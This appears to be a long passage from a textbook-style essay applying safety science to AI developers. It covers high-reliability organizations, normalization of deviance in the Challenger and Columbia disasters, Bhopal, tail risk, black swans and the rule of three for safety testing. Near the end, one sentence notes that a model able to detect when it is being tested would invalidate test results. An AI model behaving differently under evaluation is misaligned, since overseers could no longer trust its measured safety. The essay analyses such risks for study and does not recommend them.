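The number of near misses can sometimes help to show whether a clean record reflects good defenses or luck. Suppose each near miss has a 1 in 10 chance of becoming an accident. An organization with five near misses would avoid an accident 59% of the time, so a clean record would tell us little. An organization with fifty would avoid one only 0.5% of the time. If it still had a clean record, its defenses would almost certainly be better than we had assumed. This works only if people report near misses honestly and the defenses have not changed. It also helps to ask what stopped each near miss, because a designed check will probably work again, but a person who noticed a problem by chance may not notice the next one.

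Williams and Yampolskiy report another way to reconcile the theories. Shrivastava and colleagues think the theories describe different periods. In their account, discipline holds for years and accidents are rare. Daily practice slowly departs from the written procedures, and then an emergency requires close coordination that people are no longer prepared for.

### Four conditions that AI developers mostly lack

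Leveson and colleagues make the more basic criticism that researchers who study only successful organizations cannot tell whether the practices they see caused the success. The organizations studied also had advantages that few others share. Hendrycks repeats most of this criticism in his textbook.

High-reliability organizations had the advantage of stable technology. Air traffic control had hardly changed in 30 years, partly because attempts to modernize it had failed, and aircraft carriers had seen only a few major changes in nearly 75 years. Rochlin and colleagues describe more disruption on carriers, where jets and angled decks forced crews to relearn how to launch, land and park aircraft. But crews had years between such changes, whereas an AI developer may replace its main model within months. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), warned that new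 technology can make old safety lessons ineffective. *Organizing for Reliability* describes a gun drill with a step that no one could explain until a veteran of the First World War recognized that the soldier was holding the horses. An AI developer could likewise keep using checks written for a chatbot after it has moved on to agents.

Researchers disagree about how well these organizations understood their technology. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote in 1991 that people in them "know almost everything technical about what they are doing," while Weick and Sutcliffe say that the people who run these systems understand them incompletely. Both may be right, because the knowledge can be spread across many people. Rochlin and colleagues thought that probably nobody in the Navy knew every task on a carrier, but that somebody understood each one. AI developers lack even this, because no specialist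 can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers. Getting a developer's experts to talk to each other more therefore cannot fix the problem.

The researchers observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when the main goal was to launch and land aircraft safely and a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with little loss. Dulac and colleagues point out that in wartime, speed and other military goals compete with safety. They found no statistics comparing safety in peacetime and wartime, but cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake, as a sign of how combat can compromise safety.

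Frontier developers are closer to the wartime carrier, even those that describe safety as part of their mission. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, once included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that a February 2026 rewrite dropped this pledge, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a case for this, since a careful company that stops while a careless one continues may not make anyone safer, but the company's caution now depends partly on its rivals.

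The last condition is loose coupling. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart, divide the sky into sectors, and limit handoffs between sectors. Dulac and colleagues conclude that the safety of such systems supports Perrow's theory, because those systems are neither tightly coupled nor interactively complex.

AI developers can choose to meet this condition, because coupling depends largely on how they deploy a model. For example, they can put a delay between an agent's request and the action, whereas they can't come to understand their models just by deciding to. They can also pause training, and Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some of its own for two weeks.

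### Promises and outside checks

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven developers in its summer 2025 AI Safety Index. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe. The reviewers worked mainly from published documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Their grades are useful evidence of what companies disclose, but they may not reflect a company's culture, since a company with frightened staff could write excellent policies and one with a good culture might publish little.

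The Institute also found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, which it did after press reports about restrictive terms for departing employees. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic dangers. It also forbids retaliation, but its protections cover employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck has a duty to speak up. The equivalent at an AI company might be a product engineer who notices an agent behaving strangely, and the law may not protect that engineer. Requiring a channel also doesn't ensure that employees will trust it enough to use it.

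In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic unilaterally committed to this. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. If kept, these promises could lead to better evidence than any of the ratings. Much of what we know about safety culture on aircraft carriers comes from outsiders who spent long periods on board and saw how sailors behaved when things went wrong.

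Evaluators could do the same for AI if they can talk to junior staff alone, see near misses that the company has not announced, and publish their findings without its approval. If the company controls any of these, readers will have to trust it about the things the evaluators were supposed to check. Outside evaluators would also be well placed to find out who can stop a dangerous system, since Carlucci and colleagues found no one named as responsible for this in public documents.

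### Practices worth adopting anyway

Copying these organizations has not guaranteed success in hospitals. *Safety III* treats high-reliability practices as one of the current approaches to safety in healthcare, and reports that progress in reducing preventable harm has been limited outside a few areas. This is weak evidence against the practices, because hospitals may have adopted them only in part, but it is a reason to ask which practices depend on conditions that AI developers lack.

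AI developers could probably adopt the right to stop work where stopping is safe. Leveson and colleagues observe that a sailor on an aircraft carrier's flight deck can only call off a landing, which is almost always safe. Carriers usually operate where there is little other traffic, but at busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. Halting a training run or delaying a release is like calling off a landing at sea, so a developer could let any employee do it without penalty for a false alarm. Stopping an agent in the middle of a customer's work is more like breaking off a landing at a busy airport, so the developer needs a plan for doing it safely.

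Deference to expertise is harder to copy. Leveson and colleagues point out that operators who ignore procedures sometimes prevent accidents and sometimes cause them, and that usually people can only tell which in hindsight. This problem is worse when nobody is an expert on a new model. Leveson and colleagues recommend training people in standard emergency responses designed by somebody who can see the whole system. For an AI company, these might be to cut the network connection, then cancel the agent's passwords, then call a named person. Staff can practice this without understanding why the model misbehaved.

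Developers could also copy the aircraft carriers' preparation period. After a refit, a crew spends many weeks handling single aircraft, then gradually increases the number on deck. An AI company could give its staff a fixed period with each new model, starting with low-stakes tasks and adding tools and users only as they learn how it behaves. This would partly make up for unstable technology by giving people time to learn a new system before they depend on it. The company would have to keep its release schedule from shortening this period, which is hard, since even the Navy cut two weeks from the carriers' preparation to save money.

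Duplicate checks are also easy to adopt, but developers should not expect too much of them. On an aircraft carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that catches landing planes. Leveson and colleagues think that such redundancy works against random slips in loosely coupled systems, but much less well against design errors. So if three managers have to approve a release, at least one should examine the model in some way other than reading the shared test report.

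## Challenger, Columbia and Bhopal: drift into failure and its teaching cases

The Navy saved money by cutting two weeks from a carrier's preparation, and nobody seems to have thought the decision reckless. Several researchers believe disasters in well-defended systems usually grow out of decisions like this. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, described how everyday pressures move work toward danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people come to see the danger as normal. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, named the process *drift into failure*.

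### The pull toward the boundary

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. Beyond the first the company goes bankrupt, beyond the second the workload becomes unbearable, and beyond the third accidents happen. Managers push work away from bankruptcy and workers push it away from an unbearable workload, and both pressures tend to move it toward accidents.

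Suppose a restaurant's cooks clean the deep fryer every night. The owner wants to close earlier and the cooks are tired, so they start cleaning it every other night, and later once a week. Nothing goes wrong, and weekly cleaning becomes normal. Rasmussen thought that safety campaigns can counter this drift, but only while somebody keeps them going. He also expected people to use up any extra safety margin that engineers give them, and cited anti-lock brakes as an example.

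Rasmussen's most important point for AI is that defense in depth is likely to decay systematically when cost pressure dominates. When a system has several defenses, a lapse in one has no visible effect, so the people responsible may never notice it. How close one department is to an accident then depends on lapses in other departments. The arithmetic of the Swiss cheese model uses a fixed failure rate for each layer, but on Rasmussen's account the rates rise together over the years.

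To trace how the stage was set for a particular accident, Rasmussen and a colleague, Inge Svedung, developed a diagram called an *AcciMap*. It arranges decisions and conditions on six levels. One of his examples is a truck that ran off a snowy road and spilled oil into a drinking-water supply:

| Level | What the analyst records |
|---|---|
| National government | Transport policy and budgets |
| Regulators and associations | Rules on dangerous goods and tank design |
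| Local government | Road planning and maintenance |
| Company | Delivery schedules, competition and priorities |
| People and physical events | The driver's plan, the speed, the truck leaving the road |
| Equipment and surroundings | The narrow road, the snow, a boulder at the roadside |

The analyst then draws lines from the decisions to the events they influenced. Hendrycks labels the six levels differently, as government, regulators, company, management, frontline workers and the work itself, but examining every level matters more than what the levels are called.

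Dekker's model emphasizes how small the steps toward failure are. Hendrycks calls this *decrementalism*, a series of decisions that each seem harmless but together degrade safety. Dekker's best-known case is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California on January 31, 2000, killing all 88 people aboard. The threads had worn away on a large screw that moves part of the tail. In 1985, the airline greased this screw about every 700 flight hours. It lengthened the interval to 1,000 hours, then 1,200, 1,600 and finally about 2,550 in 1996. No single step lengthened the interval by more than about 60%, but together they more than tripled it.

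### Challenger and the O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its seven crew members. Hot gas had leaked from a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters. Each booster was built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, with the second ring as a backup for the first. The joints were at about 31°F that morning, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight, and cold rubber is slow to spring back into a gap.

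The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traced the problem back to the 1970s. In a 1977 pressure test, the joint opened when its designers had expected it to close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected to the design in several memos, and one from January 1979 described the position of the contractor, Morton Thiokol, as "completely unacceptable." NASA kept the design, and over the next years managers accepted more and more damage:

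| Date | What they learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into an O-ring on the second flight | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| December 1982 | The backup ring might not seal once the joint had bent open | Reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, and waived the rule requiring one in March 1983 |
| February 1984 | Two joints showed erosion on the tenth flight | Accepted the possibility of some erosion on later flights |
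| January 1985 | At 53°F, soot passed a main ring and heat reached its backup | Kept flying |
| July 1985 | A backup ring had eroded on an April flight | Imposed a restriction on launches, then waived it |

The argument for accepting erosion in 1984 was that it could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion had still sealed in the laboratory. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, objected to this kind of reasoning because the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. Erosion was therefore evidence that they did not understand the joint, and a margin calculated from that erosion could not show that the joint was safe.

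One of the safety checks probably made matters worse. Before each flight, technicians forced air between the two rings to look for leaks. NASA raised the pressure from 50 pounds per square inch to 200, and engineers later suspected that the air was blowing holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. Only one of the first nine flights had shown damage in a joint between booster segments, but more than half of the flights after the change did. Perrow would have seen this as a safeguard that added a new path to failure.

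Feynman also found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched every day for 274 years and expected to lose one shuttle. The 24 flights before the Challenger accident did not show who was right, because even at 1 in 100, there was a 79% chance of completing them all without a loss. When the program ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, which is much closer to the engineers' figure.

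The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that the cold could stop the rings from sealing. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, Thiokol executives and Marshall managers rejected calls for a delay. The Rogers Commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to that discussion. The Commission also found, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986), that Jesse Moore, who headed the final readiness review, did not know that Marshall's project manager had imposed and then waived a launch restriction.

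Vaughan's 1996 study, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, found that managers had mostly followed the rules, contrary to the common view that they had knowingly broken them to stay on schedule. Engineers reported damage to the O-rings, analyzed it and repeatedly agreed that it was acceptable, and each decision became the starting point for the next. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*, in which people see something the design did not allow for, find a reason to tolerate it once, and afterwards treat it as expected.

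Testimony before the Commission supports Vaughan on this. L. Michael Weeks, who signed the 1983 waiver, said that people in the program had considered the boosters "one of the least worrisome things we had." Some documents still listed the joint as having a working backup long after it was reclassified. The people involved do not seem to have been knowingly gambling, at least until the night before the launch. Vaughan's explanation is also more disturbing than misconduct, because hiring honest managers is not enough to prevent normalization.

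### Columbia and the foam

Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost a second shuttle when a different part failed. On January 16, 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. On February 1, as the shuttle returned to Earth, hot gas entered through the damaged front edge of the wing and destroyed it from the inside, killing all seven astronauts.

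NASA's original requirements did not allow debris from the tank to strike the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had still come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Because the shuttles kept coming home, managers came to treat foam strikes as damage to repair between flights. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster. Managers assigned an analysis but did not classify the strike as a serious anomaly, and the analysis deadline slipped until after Columbia's flight.

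While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. The engineers had to estimate the damage with software based on tests with foam and ice pieces hundreds of times smaller than the foam that had hit the wing. The Board observed that the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual rule required proof that it was safe. The same reversal had happened on the night before Challenger's launch. After the Columbia accident, investigators fired a piece of foam at a wing panel, and it made a hole about 16 inches across.

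The Board drew on Vaughan's work and concluded that NASA's organization had contributed to the accident as much as the foam had. This strongly supports her theory, because she had published it seven years earlier. Columbia also shows that an organization can learn little from its own well-known accident. NASA had redesigned the joints after Challenger and had not lost a booster since, but it had not learned to notice when it was getting used to a problem.

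### Bhopal, read two ways

Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, stored methyl isocyanate, a poisonous liquid that reacts violently with water. On the night of December 2, 1984, water got into a tank holding about 40 tons of the chemical, and the reaction sent toxic gas over the city. The first official count was 2,259 deaths, and some later estimates exceed 15,000. How the water got in is still disputed. Many investigators think workers were washing pipes without first isolating the tank, while the company blamed sabotage.

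The plant had several barriers against such a release:

| Barrier | Purpose | State that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the liquid cold so that any reaction is slow | Shut down since June |
| Temperature alarm | Warn the operators | Not working |
| Scrubber | Neutralize escaping gas | On standby, and too small for the release |
| Flare tower | Burn escaping gas | Disconnected for a pipe repair |
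| Water sprays | Knock gas out of the air | Could not reach the top of the vent |

An analyst using a barrier model sees five barriers that failed at once, apparently through terrible luck. If each of the first four barriers were out of service one day in ten, independently of the others, all four would be out together on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. The analyst would recommend repairing all of them.

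Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that the failures at Bhopal were not independent. The plant was losing money, and its managers had cut staff, training and maintenance. Rasmussen listed Bhopal with Chernobyl, the 1974 Flixborough explosion and the Zeebrugge ferry as accidents that happened because cost pressure systematically moved organizations toward an accident, not because of coincidence. On this reading, replacing the equipment would have helped only until the next round of cuts. The plant also needed a rule against storing methyl isocyanate without refrigeration, enforced by someone outside the production budget. It could also have kept a much smaller stock.

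The systemic reading is better because it explains why the barriers were out of service at the same time and why nobody hurried to fix them. The barrier reading is still useful because it lists them, and an inspector with that list could have closed the plant in November. An investigator looking for what Reason calls latent conditions would also examine the budget.

### What the AI safety texts take from these cases

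AI safety texts use Challenger more prominently than any other disaster. It opens the section on organizational risks in Hendrycks's textbook (section 1.4), as it did in the 2023 overview paper he wrote with Mazeika and Woodside. Hendrycks uses it to show that catastrophes happen even when competitive pressure is low, since the space race had largely faded by 1986. He also uses it to argue that organizations need a safety culture, citing how NASA's concern with "maintaining the pace of launches" had overtaken safety.

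These lessons are hard to reconcile. NASA had no rival, but it was under heavy pressure. In 1973 it chose Thiokol mainly because the company's bid was the cheapest, although its design ranked last of the four. NASA flew five missions in 1984 and nine in 1985, and the Rogers Commission devoted a whole chapter to "Pressures on the System." Challenger is therefore a good example of an accident without a race, but not of one without pressure. An AI developer that escaped competition, perhaps as a public project, would still have budgets and deadlines.

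Accounts of Chernobyl also conflict over the role of competition. Hendrycks cites it as another accident that happened without outside competition. Rasmussen attributed it to migration toward unsafe operation under competitive cost pressure, which is an odd explanation for a state-run Soviet plant. A more convincing account than either is that the Soviet leadership was rushing to build reactors, and that the fatal test began late at night because nearby factories needed power to meet their quotas.

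The textbook also separates the case from the theory that best explains it. Challenger appears in chapter 1, on pages 28 to 32. Rasmussen and Dekker appear about 180 pages later, without a disaster to illustrate their ideas, and Vaughan's term appears in neither place. Hendrycks instead applies drift to AI with an imagined example, in which competition leads a company to spend less on information security, a powerful model leaks, and somebody uses it to create a pathogen. He concludes that broad measures may work better than ones aimed narrowly at existential risk. That seems right, but a student would learn more about drift from the table of O-ring decisions, because it shows how each step looked to the people who took it.

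Columbia and Bhopal appear in neither section 1.4 nor the textbook's account of drift. They are taught mainly in general system-safety courses and texts, such as Leveson's. Their absence is unfortunate, because Columbia is the better case for AI developers, who release one model after another and are likely to have to decide whether a problem that did no harm last time is acceptable now. Bhopal is the better case for anyone who wants to rely on several layers of safeguards.

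### Testing the lessons

These cases were all selected because they ended badly, which distorts how we see them. Once we know that the O-rings failed, the memos about O-rings stand out from everything else the managers had to read. By the time of Columbia, the shuttle had 4,222 components whose failure could destroy it, counting those with backups, and 3,233 of them had waivers. An investigator can therefore find an alarming waiver behind almost any shuttle accident. Hindsight makes it look easier than it was for managers to know which of the thousands to worry about.

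Explaining a disaster by schedule pressure has the same weakness, because pressure also precedes successes. NASA's nine flights in 1985, for example, all returned safely. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of projects that end in disaster were under pressure, as were 80% of the projects that didn't. If 1 project in 100 ends in disaster, learning that a project is under pressure raises the estimated risk only from 1% to about 1.1%. Nobody has made this comparison for AI developers, so "the company was in a hurry" explains much less than it seems to.

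But looking only at bad outcomes can also hide a real cause. The Rogers Commission made this point with two graphs. One showed only the flights with heat damage to the O-rings, and the other showed all flights. For the kind of joint that failed on Challenger, the damaged flights had launched at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, which suggests no clear pattern. With the undamaged flights included, the pattern is hard to miss:

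| Joint temperature | Flights examined | Flights with damage to these joints |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 |

The remedy for hindsight bias is to collect the ordinary cases too, and this may strengthen a lesson instead of weakening it. An AI company that investigates only the releases that caused trouble is like the engineer with the first graph. It should also know how often the same warning signs appeared before releases that went well.

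Leveson warned that old lessons can also stop applying when the technology changes. In *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (2000), Rasmussen and Svedung argued more broadly that risk management "can no longer be based on responses to past accidents." Lessons about how organizations handle bad news probably transfer to AI better than lessons about particular safeguards, because AI companies resemble NASA more in their people than in their technology.

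### Six unlearned lessons

The most ambitious recent attempt to transfer such lessons is *Unsafe at any AUC*, published in July 2026 by Joshua Kroll and three colleagues. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy, and the title refers to Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety.) They argue that people in AI keep repeating six mistakes:

| Mistake | Past case | What they see in AI |
|---|---|---|
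| Underestimating risk | Challenger | Treating benchmark scores as safety |
| Bad incentives | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers without a veto |
| Permanent rush | Chernobyl | Talk of an "AI race" and hurried releases |
| Hiding bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Sidelined research on harms |
| Assuming that safe parts make a safe system | Chernobyl | Relying on filters and guard models |
| Shifting responsibility to operators | The fatal 2018 Uber self-driving crash | "Human in the loop" arrangements |

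They name Bhopal among their disasters, but none of the six lessons depends on it. Silicon Valley Bank is their most useful example because it shows drift in an organization that produces only decisions and documents. The bank's own stress test showed that rising interest rates would hurt it, and the risk staff then changed the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, bond losses tied to rising rates set off a run on the bank. An AI company could make the same mistake by rewriting an evaluation that its model had failed.

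Kroll and colleagues claim that the risks behind such disasters were well known beforehand and that people did not act on them for social, political and economic reasons. Hindsight makes such claims attractive, but this one is too simple for Challenger, where the people who signed the waivers mostly believed that the joint was safe. Their cases are also all disasters, so they don't show how often the same conditions lead to no accident. The column on AI lists resemblances, which are useful for suggesting questions to an auditor but are weak evidence that an accident is coming.

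They also reject the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself and criticize researchers, including Hendrycks, who in their view treat AI as so new that traditional safety concepts don't apply. They cite a 2021 paper, but the criticism does not fit his textbook, which teaches many of the same concepts. The Challenger case cannot settle the two sides' disagreement about how dangerous future systems could be.

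Their advice on dissent is more persuasive. Engineers objected before Challenger's launch, but it went ahead. Kroll and colleagues conclude that the organization has to decide beforehand that a certain kind of objection will stop the launch, so that nobody has to win the argument again each time, because permission to object is not enough. They also doubt that appointing an official critic helps, since experiments have found that assigned devil's advocates have little effect when colleagues know the dissent is a formality.

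Their model for such a commitment is the *error budget* that large internet companies use. If a company promises that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, the service may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once those minutes are used up, engineers stop launching new features until the service is stable again. Managers can override the rule, but companies deliberately make this difficult.

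This works because outages happen often and do limited damage, so a company can count them. It can't keep a budget for catastrophes because it may not survive the first one, so it would have to count warning signs instead. In 1981, NASA could have decided that any O-ring erosion would stop flights until engineers had explained it. That rule would have grounded the shuttle after its second flight, so NASA probably would not have adopted it.

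### Has an AI developer drifted?

Hendrycks ends his section on organizational risks with a story that illustrates normalized deviance without using the term. The chief risk officer of an imaginary AI company warns that the safeguards against misuse are too weak for the next model. The other executives reply that competitors do less, and the company releases the model. A hacker uses it to get unusually far into a bank's network, and the company fixes only the weakness the hacker exploited. When the risk officer objects to the following model, the chief executive answers, "That's what you said the last time, and it turned out to be fine."

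Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge in February 2026, the best-known real loosening of a safety commitment, is a poor example of drift. The company made the change in one published rewrite, which is closer to an open decision to accept more risk. The change might still turn out to be one step in a longer series, but to show that, an outsider would have to follow a single limit through several versions of the policy and know the reason for each change. Outsiders can compare published policies, but they rarely see internal records like the waivers, reviews and memos that made it possible to trace the history of the O-rings.

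A developer can check for its own drift more easily than outsiders can. Suppose it tolerates a rise of up to 20% in the rate of some dangerous behavior from one release to the next. If the rate rises by the full 20% each time, after eight increases it will be 4.3 times the original, although each release looked acceptable compared with the previous one. Comparing every release with the first would reveal this. The airline's greasing interval would also have looked alarming when compared with the original interval.

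Some limits are too strict when engineers first set them, so loosening one is not always a mistake. Rasmussen even thought that working close to a known boundary could be safer than requiring large margins that people quietly erode. The reason for a change is a better guide to whether it is justified than whether it loosens or tightens the limit. New evidence about the hazard is a good reason. "The last release was fine" and "our competitors do less" are bad reasons, because the executives in Hendrycks's story could have said both regardless of the test results.

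## Rare, extreme and unforeseen events: tail risk and black swans

A release that went well is especially weak evidence that the next one will too when most of the harm comes from rare events, because we can learn little about an exceptional release from a run of ordinary ones. A *tail event* is a rare event with very large consequences. Hendrycks gives the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic as examples. He also includes the internet, since tail events can be beneficial.

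### Thin tails and long tails

Suppose a restaurant chain records two kinds of loss. Its broken plates cost $1,000 in an average month. Because that cost is the sum of many small accidents, it follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of $200. Kitchen fires also cost $1,000 each on average, but most are cheap and a few are ruinous. With invented figures, the chance that a fire costs more than *x* dollars (for *x* of at least 200) is

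$$P(\text{cost} > x) = \left(\frac{200}{x}\right)^{1.25}$$

| Cost | A month's plates exceed it | A fire exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 18 |
| $10,000 | Practically never | 1 in 133 |
| $100,000 | Practically never | 1 in 2,400 |
| $1 million | Practically never | 1 in 42,000 |

Plate costs have a *thin tail*, with the worst 1% of months accounting for about 1.5% of the total. Fire costs have a *long tail*, with the worst 1% of fires accounting for about 40% of the total. Half of all fires cost less than $350, so the average cost does not describe a typical fire.

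Hendrycks writes that "in thin-tailed distributions, tail events do not exist." This shorthand is not literally true. A bell curve has no upper limit, and the plates will cost more than $2,000 in one month out of 3.5 million. Thin-tailed quantities have extremes, but these are too small and too rare to dominate the total. The shorthand is harmless in his example of height, since nobody is 100 meters tall, but it could lead an engineer to treat an unlikely failure as impossible. An engineer may also mistake a long tail for a thin one, because a record of 50 fires has a 69% chance of containing none that cost more than $10,000.

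The average of a long-tailed quantity settles slowly for the same reason. For the plates, four times as much data halves the typical error in the average. For these fires, halving the error takes about 32 times as much data. A record of 100 fires has a 37% chance of containing none of the worst 1%, and its average will then be around $600 instead of $1,000. A single $1 million fire would push that average above $10,000. Hendrycks says such averages settle eventually, but this is true only if the underlying average is finite. If the exponent in the formula were 1 instead of 1.25, the expected cost would be infinite and the average would never settle. Real losses have a ceiling, though it may be far above anything on record.

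We can sometimes guess how heavy a risk's tail is without data by asking whether one failure can set off others. The review questions in AI Safety Book's *Tail Events and Black Swans* contrast shark attacks, which are thin-tailed because a shark can rarely attack many people at once, with forest fires, which spread from tree to tree. A chatbot's wrong answer to one person is usually more like a shark attack, but an error can spread like a forest fire among agents that act on each other's messages.

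### What the incident data show

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyzed the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which contained 1,498 incidents on June 10, 2026. Of these, 567 involved malicious actors and 314 involved failures or limitations of AI systems. The tracker rates each incident's severity for ten kinds of harm. The paper measured how concentrated these ratings were, using extensions of the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. Environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms were the most concentrated.

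This does not establish that AI harms have a long tail. The ratings rank harms from 1 to 5 without measuring their size. An incident rated 5 might be ten times or a million times as bad as one rated 1, and nothing can score higher than 5. On the same scale, the restaurant's fires would look little more extreme than its plates. A kind of harm may also look concentrated because few incidents involve it.

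The records are incomplete too. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that people report so few AI harms that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists reporting bias among the limitations of incident data. If people report large harms more often than small ones, the missing cases also distort the shape of the distribution. To find that shape, researchers would need to record the size of each loss in dollars, injuries or people affected.

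*Taming Black Swans* (Downey, 2023) describes statistical tools for identifying long tails and better predicting rare events, and applies them to earthquakes, asteroids and stock market crashes. This is a reason to doubt Hendrycks's statement that long tails leave the standard statistical tools "useless," although averages and ordinary regression do work badly for long-tailed data. AI researchers could use the existing methods if they had a record of event sizes like the one earthquake researchers have.

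### A lottery that turns on a fraction of a percent

Hendrycks uses a lottery to explain why small errors in probability matter. A player almost always wins $15 but has a 0.1% chance of losing $10,000, so the expected result is a gain of $4.985:

$$0.999 \times 15 - 0.001 \times 10{,}000 = 4.985$$

If the chance of losing is 0.3% instead, the expected result is a loss of $15.045:

$$0.997 \times 15 - 0.003 \times 10{,}000 = -15.045$$

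Hendrycks concludes that cost-benefit analysis is unsuitable for long-tailed data, especially for events nobody foresaw. He is right that a precise answer would be false comfort, but the calculation still gives the player a threshold for judging the evidence. The lottery breaks even when the chance of losing is about 0.15%, so playing is sensible only if there is good reason to think the true chance is lower.

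He also recommends thinking about extremes as well as averages, and quotes a saying often attributed to the economist Milton Friedman that nobody should walk across a river just because it is four feet deep on average. It may be eight feet deep in the middle.

### Can a predicted catastrophe be a black swan?

Europeans long used "black swan" to mean something impossible, until Dutch explorers found black swans in Australia in 1697. Nassim Nicholas Taleb gave the phrase its modern meaning in his 2007 book *The Black Swan*. *AGI as a Black Swan Event* summarizes his definition of a black swan as an event that surprises the observer, has a major impact, and afterwards seems more predictable than it was because people invent explanations for it.

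Hendrycks's working definition is "a tail event that was largely unpredictable to most people before it happened," which drops the condition about hindsight. COVID-19 counts under this definition, although epidemiologists had warned governments for years. A great earthquake in California would not, because people there know that one is coming. Elsewhere he calls black swans unknown unknowns, which "are not even on our radar," and *Safety Engineering* (Hendrycks, 2024) describes them as "essentially unpredictable unknowns." COVID-19 would not meet either of these stricter descriptions.

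Under Taleb's definition, whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. Hendrycks retells the story of a turkey whose keepers feed it well until the day they take it to the slaughterhouse, which surprises the turkey but not the butcher. If an AI system that its developers could no longer control caused a catastrophe of the kind many researchers have predicted, those researchers, like the butcher, would not be surprised, so the catastrophe would not be a black swan to them.

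Under the textbook's definition, the same catastrophe could be a black swan for everyone, even those who expected it, if most people did not. The label therefore depends on how widely these risks are known, and it fits less well as more courses teach them.

Even the researchers might be surprised by how the catastrophe happened, just as a restaurant manager who expects a fire sooner or later may never have suspected the coffee maker. Separating the outcome from its cause is more useful than calling the event a black swan, because people can prepare for an outcome they foresee even if they can't foresee the cause. Calling a predicted disaster a black swan also excuses those who ignored the prediction. People can still estimate a probability for an event they call a black swan. LessWrong's *Black Swans* points out that anyone who decides how much to prepare for such an event is in effect assigning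 it one.

### What 10,000 clean tests prove

People often reason that because a disaster has not happened, it will not. Hendrycks replies that an absence of evidence "is not strong evidence of absence." He later says, more precisely, that it counts as evidence only if we would have expected to see something by now. Statisticians can quantify how strong that evidence is.

If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

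$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*. After *n* trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The earlier estimates for hazardous operations and model releases came from the same reasoning.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 safety tests on a model and sees no dangerous answers. The failure rate is probably below 0.03%, or about 3.5 nines of reliability. That could still mean up to 300,000 dangerous answers if people use the model a billion times. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't show that. If a failure happens once in a million uses, there is a 99% chance that 10,000 tests would miss it, yet it would happen about 1,000 times in a billion uses. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion, the developer would need to run three billion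 tests without seeing a dangerous answer.

The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that somebody recognizes a failure when it occurs. A model that can detect when it is being tested violates the first assumption.

### Measuring rare failures without billions of tests

Developers can learn more from each test if they measure how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, estimated the probability that each request would produce a harmful answer, instead of recording one answer as safe or unsafe. The highest of these probabilities rose in a regular pattern as they added requests, so they could extend the trend to a much larger number. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.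 The method assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test set.

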